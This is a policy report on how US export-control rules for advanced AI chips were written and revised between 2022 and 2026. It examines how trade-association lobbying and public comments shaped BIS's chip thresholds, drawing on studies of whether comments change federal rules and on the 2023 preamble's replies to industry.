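# How Trade Association Lobbying Changes Compute Governance Rules Between Draft and Final Form

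## How US chip rules are written and who lobbies on them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs, using controls on chips, data centers or training runs above a set size. The United States does this mainly through export controls on advanced chips, which it introduced in October 2022 and has revised every year since. Trade associations, which companies in an industry fund to represent them, have contested these rules in written comments, public letters and private meetings. The rules have changed a great deal over those four years, sometimes as industry asked and sometimes against its wishes. Judging whether lobbying caused the changes requires some knowledge of how the United States writes chip rules, which differs from how it writes most regulations.

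*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for starting AI governance with chips. AI development depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and officials can count, adding up their total performance. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center with a large power supply, which outsiders can detect. A handful of companies also dominate key steps in making the chips. The paper warns that better algorithms and hardware can weaken chip controls, and that buyers have reason to look for ways around them. It advises governments to regularly review which technologies they control.

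### What a license requirement does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. Its rules form the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which exporters work through in steps.

The exporter starts by looking up the item on a control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in 2022. The entry relies on total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 4,990. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the entry. Since then, the strictest paragraph has covered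 chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area.

License requirements also depend on the destination and the customer. The EAR sort countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. The location of a buyer's ultimate parent company matters too, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same license requirement as its parent. An exporter's knowledge of the intended use can also trigger a requirement. If a license exception applies, the exporter has standing permission to ship under stated conditions without applying for a license. Otherwise, the exporter must apply to BIS, where officials decide under a published review policy. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and a presumption of approval for most other destinations.

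Lobbyists can target any of these steps, and the least conspicuous can matter most. A softer review policy can open a market even if the chip stays on the control list and the threshold doesn't change. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, so without that rule much of the trade would escape US controls.

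### Binding first, comments afterwards

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency publishes a proposed rule, which is a nonbinding draft, and opens a docket, the public file of comments and other documents. It later issues a final rule and responds to the main comments in its preamble, the explanatory text at the front. Comments carry weight in large part because an agency that fails to address a serious objection risks losing in court.

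Export controls are largely exempt from this system. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts BIS's work under it, with narrow exceptions, from the general law's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS can therefore issue binding rules without first publishing a draft, and a trade association cannot sue under the general law if BIS ignores its comment. However, the same section requires that one committee in each house of Congress receive advance notice of any proposed change to the EAR, with reasons.

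BIS usually issues chip controls as interim final rules. These take legal effect immediately or soon after, and BIS invites comments and may revise the text later. Agencies often reserve this form for emergencies, according to the American Action Forum, a nonprofit cited in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), but BIS uses it routinely for chips. The newest one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published, and gave the public 60 days from then to comment. The process does not have to produce a settled text. BIS revised the 2022 rule with interim final rules in 2023 and revised those with another in 2024.

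Industry objected to this sequence early. In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2023), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to "return to regular order" and publish significant new rules as proposals first. SIA accepted that officials could reject any comment on security grounds, but complained that they had acted without knowing enough about supply chains and that many of the resulting errors were avoidable. BIS had shown the rule to its technical advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, but SIA called the timetable irregular and compressed, and the subject was too complex for those panels to handle alone.

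SIA also made a legal argument based on the section of ECRA that covers emerging and foundational technologies, which requires notice and comment. It said that China-specific chip controls were the standard example when Congress debated that section, and that BIS had listed AI chipsets among the technologies it was studying for control under it. BIS had nonetheless issued the 2022 rule under its other powers.

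In the preamble to the 2023 revision, BIS agreed that consultation before a rule reduces unintended consequences, but it defended issuing the 2022 rule before consulting. It wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS also disputed that proposed rules were its usual practice. It said they had been common during an earlier reform that moved items from the State Department's stricter arms-export rules to the EAR, which was not urgent because those items were already controlled. Before that reform, it said, the vast majority of its rules had come out as direct final or interim final rules. It added that ECRA allowed it to impose controls without a proposal.

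The stockpiling argument is persuasive for October 2022, when Chinese firms could still buy the goods that BIS was about to cut off, but it does not apply to every later rule. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the treatment of certain chips for China, which gave firms no reason to stockpile beforehand, yet BIS issued it as a final rule from the start. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, gave companies four months before they had to comply. BIS could have held a round of comments in that time, although the Biden administration, which issued the rule, had only days left in office.

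### What counts as a draft

When an agency publishes a proposed rule, outsiders can compare that draft with the final text. Chip rules rarely have a public draft, so this report has to use "draft" and "final" more loosely.

The best-documented comparison is between the October 2022 interim rule and its October 2023 revision. Both are public, and BIS replied to the 43 comments it received in between, which covered 78 topics. Readers can compare the texts to see which requests BIS adopted.

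In a May 2025 press release, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so the rule stayed on the books for eighteen months without practical force. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release itself amounted to a rule.

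Sometimes a rule's text also leaks, or reporters describe it, before publication. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the plan for the November 2026 rule, citing two people familiar with the process. Such evidence can show that a rule was coming and roughly what it would do. It seldom shows whether a clause changed in the last weeks, because the reader has only what a source chose to share. Ordinary proposed and final rules do exist in neighboring fields, such as US controls on outbound investment.

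### Where lobbying can enter

The technical advisory committees see some rules first. BIS consulted them before October 2022, and afterwards "engaged extensively" with them to revise the performance limits in ECCN 3A090, which determine what products a company may sell. These discussions leave a much smaller public record than comments do.

Before publication, the White House budget office's regulatory staff review significant rules and meet with outside parties. The National Security Council can also shape a rule directly. For example, BIS (2026) described the November 2026 rule in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the Council, so a company that had spent months briefing BIS may have been lobbying the wrong office.

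Written comments are the most visible lobbying channel, but the public record of them is incomplete because companies may file a confidential version and leave a redacted one in the docket. After publishing a rule, BIS also answers frequently asked questions (FAQs), and these answers can narrow the rule's reach without amending it. SIA welcomed an FAQ in which BIS stated that certain assembly, testing and packaging plants fell outside the 2022 controls, and asked the agency to add that interpretation to the rule.

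Companies can also try to influence chip rules through Congress. In 2023, BIS summarized a comment from a member of Congress who passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad. Lawmakers can hold hearings, write letters and draft bills, and two committees receive notice of a change before the public does. Executives of the largest companies can ask to see the Commerce Secretary or the President, an option that most members of a trade association lack. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised clients to consider raising concerns directly, through trade associations or in the docket.

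### Who wants what

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents chip companies, and its case rests on revenue. Overseas customers buy more than 80 percent of what the US industry sells, and China alone accounted for 36 percent of its chip revenue in 2021. SIA argues that these sales fund the research that keeps American chips ahead, so a control that reduces sales too much weakens the lead it is supposed to protect. It also warned that complicated rules push foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products even where no control applies. It wanted narrow controls that allies share and more notice of upcoming rules.

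Makers of chipmaking equipment have their own association, SEMI. China was the largest market for their machines when SIA wrote, and American toolmakers particularly fear controls that bind them while Dutch and Japanese competitors keep selling. They can therefore have a commercial interest in more regulation, as long as it also covers their foreign competitors.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, worry about liability. Their trade associations include the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has more than 400 members. In its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024), SIIA argued that any reporting duty should fall on the customer, because customers' content is encrypted and a cloud provider generally cannot see what they run. It also asked for an exhaustive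 list of restricted entities and for equal treatment of foreign providers, so that customers would have no reason to leave American ones. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents a wider range of companies, from hardware makers to cloud services, so it must reconcile members whose interests can conflict.

Individual firms lobby alongside their associations. Nvidia designs most of the chips that ECCN 3A090 was meant to control, so a small change in a threshold can determine whether one of its products needs an export license. Oracle rents out computing power from data centers in many countries, so it has more at stake in which countries chips can be sent to without a license.

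On the other side are legislators and researchers who see a lead in computing power as a security asset and gaps in the rules as a threat to it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November 2026 rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Progress have argued for stronger enforcement or against sales of advanced chips to China. These groups lobby too, and may have some influence when a rule is tightened.

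BIS is responsible for pursuing both camps' aims, rather than being neutral between them. The 2023 preamble describes a "calibrated approach" that restricts China without undercutting American technology leadership, and ECRA requires the government to weigh the economic effects of controls. When industry argues that a rule hurts American companies, it is appealing to a purpose that Congress gave the agency.

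### Two questions and several rival explanations

The first question about any changed provision is whether it moved towards what industry had requested. A reader can usually answer this by comparing the draft and final text with the requests. Such a change does not necessarily loosen the rules, because many requests have little to do with looser rules. SIIA asked BIS to define precisely when a company counts as headquartered in an embargoed country, and SIA wanted the agency to name the Chinese chip factories that the controls covered. Granting either request could make the rules stricter and easier to enforce. A revision can also simplify a test, as industry wanted, and cover more chips.

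It is much harder to tell whether the request caused the change. A revision that adopts an unusual suggestion in the association's own terms is fairly good evidence, but one that only moves in a direction several parties wanted is weak evidence, and chip rules nearly always involve several parties. Other causes can also produce changes that look like lobbying successes or failures.

Regulators sometimes tighten rules in response to evasion. After a threshold appears, chip makers can design products that fall just below it, and buyers can rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to import. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the November 2026 rule as a response to the second practice. Scandal can speed up such a response. The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, amid reports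 about his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a data-center company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms.

Diplomacy can also change chip rules. One reason Commerce gave for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the compliance-research firm Kharon, was the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to "second-tier status." Industry and allied governments had both protested, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last week, and the Trump administration also had its own political reasons to discard it.

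Agencies also correct their own mistakes. BIS wrote that it had expected the 2022 rule to have some unintended effects and had issued it as an interim rule partly so that it could fix them. In May 2026, its guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad resolved an ambiguity that *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) traces to the agency's incomplete withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Industry comments may cause such corrections by pointing out the errors, but it would be a stretch to call that troubling influence.

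### Timeline, 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: An interim final rule creates ECCN 3A090 and the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- October 2023: BIS issues two interim final rules, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment, which rewrite the thresholds and cover more countries.
- April 2024: Another interim final rule from BIS revises and clarifies the October 2023 pair.
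- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), an interim final rule, extends controls on chipmaking tools and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.
- January 15, 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule from BIS, sets up worldwide chip licensing and controls some AI model weights, the learned parameters of a trained system.
- January 16, 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an interim final rule, adds checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips.
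- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it, as *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.
- September 30, 2025: An interim final rule extends restrictions on listed foreign companies to affiliates they own by half or more; according to the Federal Register (2025), BIS then stays it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026.
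- January 15, 2026: A final rule from BIS moves license applications for certain chips to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- May 31, 2026: Guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that the license requirement still covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries.
- November 19, 2026: An interim final rule from BIS restricts remote access to AI chips, adds license requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

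## Statistical studies of whether comments change federal rules

A single case rarely shows whether a comment caused an agency to revise a rule or merely came before the revision. To address this, political scientists have compared hundreds or thousands of comments with the changes agencies made to many rules. Several have found that agencies often move towards what commenters asked for, especially when the commenters are businesses. Others have found that agencies change a great deal that nobody commented on. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary domestic regulation, where an agency publishes a draft and a court may later review the result, so it is only a rough baseline for chip rules.

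### Comparing drafts with final rules

Early researchers doubted that comments mattered much. Susan Webb Yackee's review of the field, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), cites Golden (1998) and West (2004) as arguing that few if any major changes happen during the comment period. On this view, most of the bargaining ends before the agency publishes its draft.

Yackee, a political scientist, had reached a different result in *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006). She collected 1,444 interest-group comments on 40 rules from four federal agencies. Human coders compared the comments with the draft and final rules, recording how each rule had changed and whether the agency had adopted the main changes commenters requested. The final rules tended to move in the direction commenters wanted, and agencies often adopted their specific recommendations. This design can't separate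 the comments' effect from other influences between draft and final form, including a White House review after the comment period closes.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with business's share of the comments. Compliance costs usually fall on a few industries, so those industries have a strong reason to comment, and companies often bring specialized knowledge that officials value. If the pattern holds for chips, business influence should be strongest on technical rules that few outsiders are equipped to discuss. According to Yackee's review, such a bias does not necessarily mean that business has captured the agency.

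Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) used the same number of rules and comments and found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. It also found that agencies responded less to groups when Congress had given clear instructions. For chip controls, the first finding suggests that groups have less influence, because Congress watches the controls closely, but the second suggests that they have more, because Congress leaves BIS to choose the thresholds.

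In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially when a coalition represents many different kinds of organizations. A trade association that speaks for one industry may lack that advantage unless it recruits allies from outside the industry.

### How much rules change anyway

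Agencies revise their drafts heavily no matter who comments. Andrew Leahey split rules into the individual instructions they impose on regulated parties and reported his main result in the title of a blog post, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. So a change to a provision after industry objected to it is, by itself, weak evidence of influence.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, took the same approach further by using a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings to the individual obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that drew five or more commenters, against 51.5 percent of the rest. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall difference may arise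 because heavily contested rules change more throughout. Opposition did not clearly produce more revision than support. The agency revised 62.3 percent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter.

Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 draft obligations. Since the agency revised roughly 6,300, about nine in ten of the revised obligations had no matching comment. That share is probably too high, because more than half of the comments in the EPA files consist only of an attachment, a format that many organizations use, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments.

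Their software measured change by scoring how closely each obligation's final wording resembled the draft, but its scores matched human readers' judgments poorly on whether an edit was cosmetic or substantive. This weakness would matter even more for chip rules. Replacing one number in ECCN 3A090 barely alters the wording but can decide whether a company needs a license to sell its main product, and the software could easily count that obligation as unchanged.

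Commenters' chances also depend on what they ask for. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for a different policy. Many requests in chip dockets are for clarification, including SIA's request about packaging plants. Agencies grant such requests often enough that a success is weak evidence of an association's power over policy.

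### Citing a comment without acting on it

Agencies often cite particular comments in the preamble to a final rule, but Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) gives good reason not to treat these citations as evidence of influence. Love tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agency citations to comments came with no responsive change to that text. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues report in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) that Love also found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

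Citation counts are better read as a measure of attention than of influence. The two-thirds figure may include cited comments that supported the draft and required no change, and the remaining third may include revisions that an agency made for its own reasons before citing a comment that happened to agree, so the two shares are not failure and success rates. Kinnard (2026) used citation counts to study comments from members of Congress on proposals by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He found that the SEC responded more to well-argued comments than to powerful members, but his data cannot show whether the well-argued comments changed any rules.

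Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a legally defensible record while keeping control of policy. According to Levin (2025), courts for decades treated the duty to reply to comments as part of the test for whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself. An agency can therefore protect its rule by describing an objection and explaining why it disagrees. Consistent with this account, the Mercatus study found that agencies replied in much more detail to legal objections than to other comments but rarely changed policy because of them. Organized interests also filed massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits, according to research described by Holm and Goodwin (*Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, 2025).

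This motive should be much weaker at BIS. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the general law exempts rules involving "a military or foreign affairs function" from public comment. Export controls are also largely exempt from judicial review under that law. A company might still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it could not normally win by showing that BIS had ignored its comment.

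BIS nonetheless answered comments on 78 topics when it revised the 2022 chip rule. It probably had other reasons, such as explaining the rule to exporters who must follow it or showing Congress that it had considered the economic effects. Its replies are therefore less likely than another agency's to have been written to satisfy a judge, which makes them better evidence of how officials reasoned. But BIS can also dismiss a strong objection with little legal risk, so commenters' success rates at the EPA or the SEC may overstate what a comment can achieve at BIS. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, blames court enforcement for businesses' advantage in rulemaking. If that is right, export controls lack one important source of the bias.

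Freedom from court challenges also affects whether an agency rewrites a provision or drops it when it yields to pressure. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which researchers describe their study of SEC rules, reports that ordinary investors seemed to influence what the agency dropped more than what it adopted. The researchers suggest that rewriting a proposal carries legal risk and requires more procedure, so an agency under pressure may find it easier to abandon a provision. BIS faces fewer of these obstacles and can amend a chip rule as often as it likes.

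### Comments on AI policy

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what evidence different kinds of commenters gave officials on AI policy, but did not measure whether the comments changed anything. Their study bears on the worry that AI companies dominate regulators because the companies know more.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket concerned AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. The set includes requests for information as well as proposed rules. Of 13,698 comments, they removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns, in which thousands of people may send nearly identical letters. They cited *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2022), which found that such campaigns have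 little measurable influence on final rules. Chip dockets seldom attract mass campaigns, given that the 2022 rule drew only 43 comments.

That left 2,664 comments. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. On about 100 comments that they had annotated by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, and roughly 80 percent of what it extracted was correct. The team then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, and sorted commenters by type. The tool that classified organizations was right 84 percent of the time on a test set. The team kept only high-confidence results, but a few associations may still be in the wrong group.

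Longer comments cite more sources, so raw counts would mostly reflect length. Tran and colleagues therefore used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely, to estimate how many sources each type of commenter would cite in comments of equal length. They also adjusted for differences in citation counts between dockets and between organizations.

A comment of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and nearly seven if it came from a trade association or coalition, a ratio of 1.67 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.33 to 2.08). The gap was widest for legal sources, with trade groups citing 3.3 times as many as businesses. They also cited 2.3 times as many government documents. For research articles the ratio was 1.13, too close to 1 to count as a difference. Only 7 of the 443 research works that trade groups cited were their own, compared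 with 117 of 748 for businesses.

Tran and colleagues read this as a division of labor. Firms write comments that rest on informal sources and their own standing, while the associations that represent them address regulators in legal and governmental terms. SIA's January 2023 comment on the chip rule fits this description, since SIA based part of its argument on how Congress had written the export control statute. But the averages don't show coordination, because the researchers compared firms as a group with associations as a group, not each association with its own members. The same gap would appear if associations employed more lawyers.

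Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) introduced the idea of information capture. She argued that Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter what enters a rulemaking, so participants have reason to submit too much information rather than too little. This gives companies that can afford to produce technical material in bulk an advantage over everyone who has to read it. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in the evidence that commenters cite, and found little support for the idea that comments alone allow it. Businesses cited less evidence than every other type of commenter except individuals, while universities and civil society groups cited far more research.

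This result is a weak test of Wagner's theory. Wagner is concerned with sheer volume, but the regression compares comments of equal length. The team also excluded supplementary attachments, including appended reports, which may contain much of the volume. A chip company's most valuable information is its own, such as sales forecasts or the performance of an unreleased product. The company doesn't need to cite a source for this information and may submit it in a confidential filing that never reaches the public docket. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They could not test influence on outcomes because many of the dockets they studied had not yet led to any regulation.

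### Lobbying outside the docket

Comment studies miss private conversations, some of which take place before there is a draft to comment on. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) examined these conversations by surveying people who had taken part early in Department of Transportation rulemakings. Lobbyists seemed able to put items on an agency's agenda and keep others off it. When they block a rule, there is no draft or final text to compare, so these studies can miss lobbyists' biggest successes.

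Private access can also make written comments look more effective than they are, because a statistical study that measures only the comments will attribute to them any changes that resulted from private conversations. In a study of one state's rules, Yackee found that the most successful groups had the resources both to file formal comments and to talk to officials off the record.

Review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a little easier to observe. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that industry supplied 65 percent of participants in the office's meetings with outsiders, while public interest groups supplied 12 percent. It also reports that rules discussed in those meetings were 29 percent more likely to change. The center favors stronger regulation, and lobbyists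 may seek meetings on the rules that are already most likely to change. Still, Haeder and Yackee compared the text agencies sent for final review with the text they published, and found that rules lobbied at that stage between 2005 and 2011 changed by 18 percent on average.

National security rules are largely missing from this literature. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* lists systematic evidence of influence at the Federal Reserve, the EPA, the Departments of Transportation and Labor, and the White House review office, none of which writes export controls. Results from one agency may not carry over to another. Wagner concluded in later work on how agencies deliberate with outsiders that these exchanges influence rules but that practice varies substantially between agencies.

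The samples also leave out rules that agencies issue without asking for comments first. Minovi (2025), in *Access Denied*, counted 182 such rules among roughly 600 that six science agencies issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration. Agencies choose when to skip comments, and the formal model in *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* shows that ignoring this choice can lead to wrong conclusions about how comments affect policy. The samples leave out nearly all chip rules. For example, a study that compares proposed rules with final ones could not include the October 2022 controls, because BIS never published a proposal.

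## Comments and official replies: the 2022 chip rule and its 2023 revision

In October 2023, BIS published replies on 78 topics raised in comments on its October 2022 chip controls. These replies are the fullest record of how BIS revises a chip rule, and they let outsiders compare a request with the official answer and the amended clause. They need careful handling because BIS did not name the commenters and at least one reply contradicts the rule it accompanied.

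### The 2022 test and Nvidia's A800

Under the original ECCN 3A090, BIS required a license for China only if a chip reached limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The processing limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the transfer limit as 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions over every connection except those to volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor. Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results.

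BIS applied a presumption of denial to nearly all applications to send such chips to China and left few license exceptions available. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* lists exceptions for replacement parts and government use among them. A separate entry, 3A991.p, put much lighter controls on much weaker chips. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, it covered any chip that performed at least 8 trillion operations per second or moved at least 150 gigabytes per second. 3A090 applied only to chips that met both of its limits, so a designer could avoid it by getting below one.

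Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 for processing power (312 trillion operations per second × 16 bits), above the limit of 4,800, and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. Nvidia soon cut the link speed to 400, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800, which did not need a license.

Buyers of the A800 lost some speed only when they connected many of the chips. BIS said it revised the rule in 2023 partly because it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models. It named no product, but the A800 fits the description.

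### How the 2023 test works

The revised entry relies on TPP and a new measure, performance density. The exact formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what AI chips do. The formula includes a factor of 2 because industry datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. The A100 performs about 156 trillion of these steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

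One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that BIS had never defined "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The definition could decide whether a chip needed a license. If a company counted each multiply-accumulate step as one operation, an A100 would score 2,496, just over half the threshold. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and settled several other points in new technical notes. A chip that works at several bit lengths takes its highest score, so the A100's much lower result at 32 bits (about 19.5 × 32 = 624) does not count. Companies must also use the figures for dense matrices, not the higher datasheet figures for sparse matrices, where a chip can skip the zeros.

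Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only logic made with non-planar transistors, the type that advanced factories use. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of about 6.04. The strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 if their density is at least 5.92.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with half the processing units of an A100 on half the area would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 2022 threshold, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would fall under 3A090.a. A third of an A100, with a TPP of 1,664, would also be covered. A quarter, at 1,248, would not, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them all.

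A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers less dense chips. It applies at a TPP of 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2, up to the limits of 3A090.a. Designers could still stay just below these thresholds. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,390 and a density of 3.1 meets neither test, and Nvidia later designed its H20 to avoid both.

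### A reply that the rule contradicts

The A800 came under control in 2023 because BIS removed the transfer-rate limit from 3A090. But in Topic 21, BIS told a commenter who had asked how to calculate the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090."

In section C.1 of the preamble, BIS says it replaced all of the old paragraph a, including its four subparagraphs, with simpler paragraphs. The new list entry tests TPP and density and contains no transfer rate. The transfer rate now appears only in 3A991.p, at the old figure of 150 gigabytes per second, and the technical notes there still don't explain how to calculate it. Exporters are bound by the list entry rather than the reply, so an A800 seller who relied on the reply would have broken the law.

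BIS may have written the reply for an earlier version of the rule. Other leftovers in the document point the same way:

- The preamble refers readers to a section C.1.F, but section C.1 ends at E.
- Several entries cite a "Note 4" to 3A090, which has three numbered notes apart from its technical notes. Note 3 mentions chips excluded "under Note 2 or 3", although it excludes nothing itself.
- In Topic 18, BIS invites information on China's own chipmaking capabilities under question 5 of its closing list. The published question 5 is about the limits in 3A090, which another passage calls question 6.

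The most likely explanation is that BIS deleted a note and a question late in the drafting and missed some of the cross-references to them. If so, the note was probably a second exclusion from the chip controls. Chip companies may have welcomed it, but no public record shows what it covered or who objected to it. The two published texts are a year apart, and bargaining over the wording may have continued until the last weeks of drafting.

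### Finding SIA among the unnamed commenters

BIS attributed each point to "a commenter" or "another commenter". The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) filed a 17-page comment on January 13, 2023, and comparing it with BIS's numbered topics shows where officials were answering SIA. In Topic 1, a commenter warned that smaller firms and even large multinationals might "over-comply" out of "an abundance of caution". SIA used both phrases in the same argument. Topic 5, on publishing proposed rules first, follows SIA's account of past practice almost clause by clause. Topics 4, 7, 38, 41, 52 and 72 also closely match its comment.

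The comparison also shows that "another" commenter in the preamble may not be a different organization. In Topic 6, BIS describes one commenter asking it to publish its reasons for existing chip controls and another asking for fuller licensing data, including statistics on pending and conditional licenses. Both requests appear in SIA's filing in nearly the same words. In Topic 40, BIS likewise attributes two of SIA's questions to different commenters. Officials may have split one filing, or other organizations may have copied SIA's language into their own. Either way, a reader cannot tell from the preamble how many organizations made a given request.

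On the matched topics, SIA gained little that changed what its members could sell. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the chip entry and gave companies 30 days before most provisions took effect. It agreed to invite public comments for its next annual report to Congress, which by law must describe how controls affect American technological leadership. It declined to make proposed rules its normal practice. It did not promise to publish its reasons for existing controls, though it said it tried to share them in closed sessions of its advisory committees. On the licensing data, it cited a confidentiality statute.

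SIA's most commercially important request appears in Topic 38. The association wanted allies to adopt the same restrictions on what their citizens and companies could do for Chinese chip factories. It asked BIS, if allies refused, to license civilian sales wherever foreign suppliers offered good substitutes. BIS summarized this as a comment on the foreign direct product rules and replied that it was continuously reviewing those rules. It did not address the licensing policy.

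The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also asked what evidence could overcome the presumption of denial for 3A090 chips, and whether a purely civilian use such as healthcare or gaming would be enough. None of the 78 topics in the preamble covers this question. The preamble is therefore an incomplete record of what industry wanted, and a success rate based on it will miss requests that officials left out.

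### Counting the replies on Topics 19 to 43

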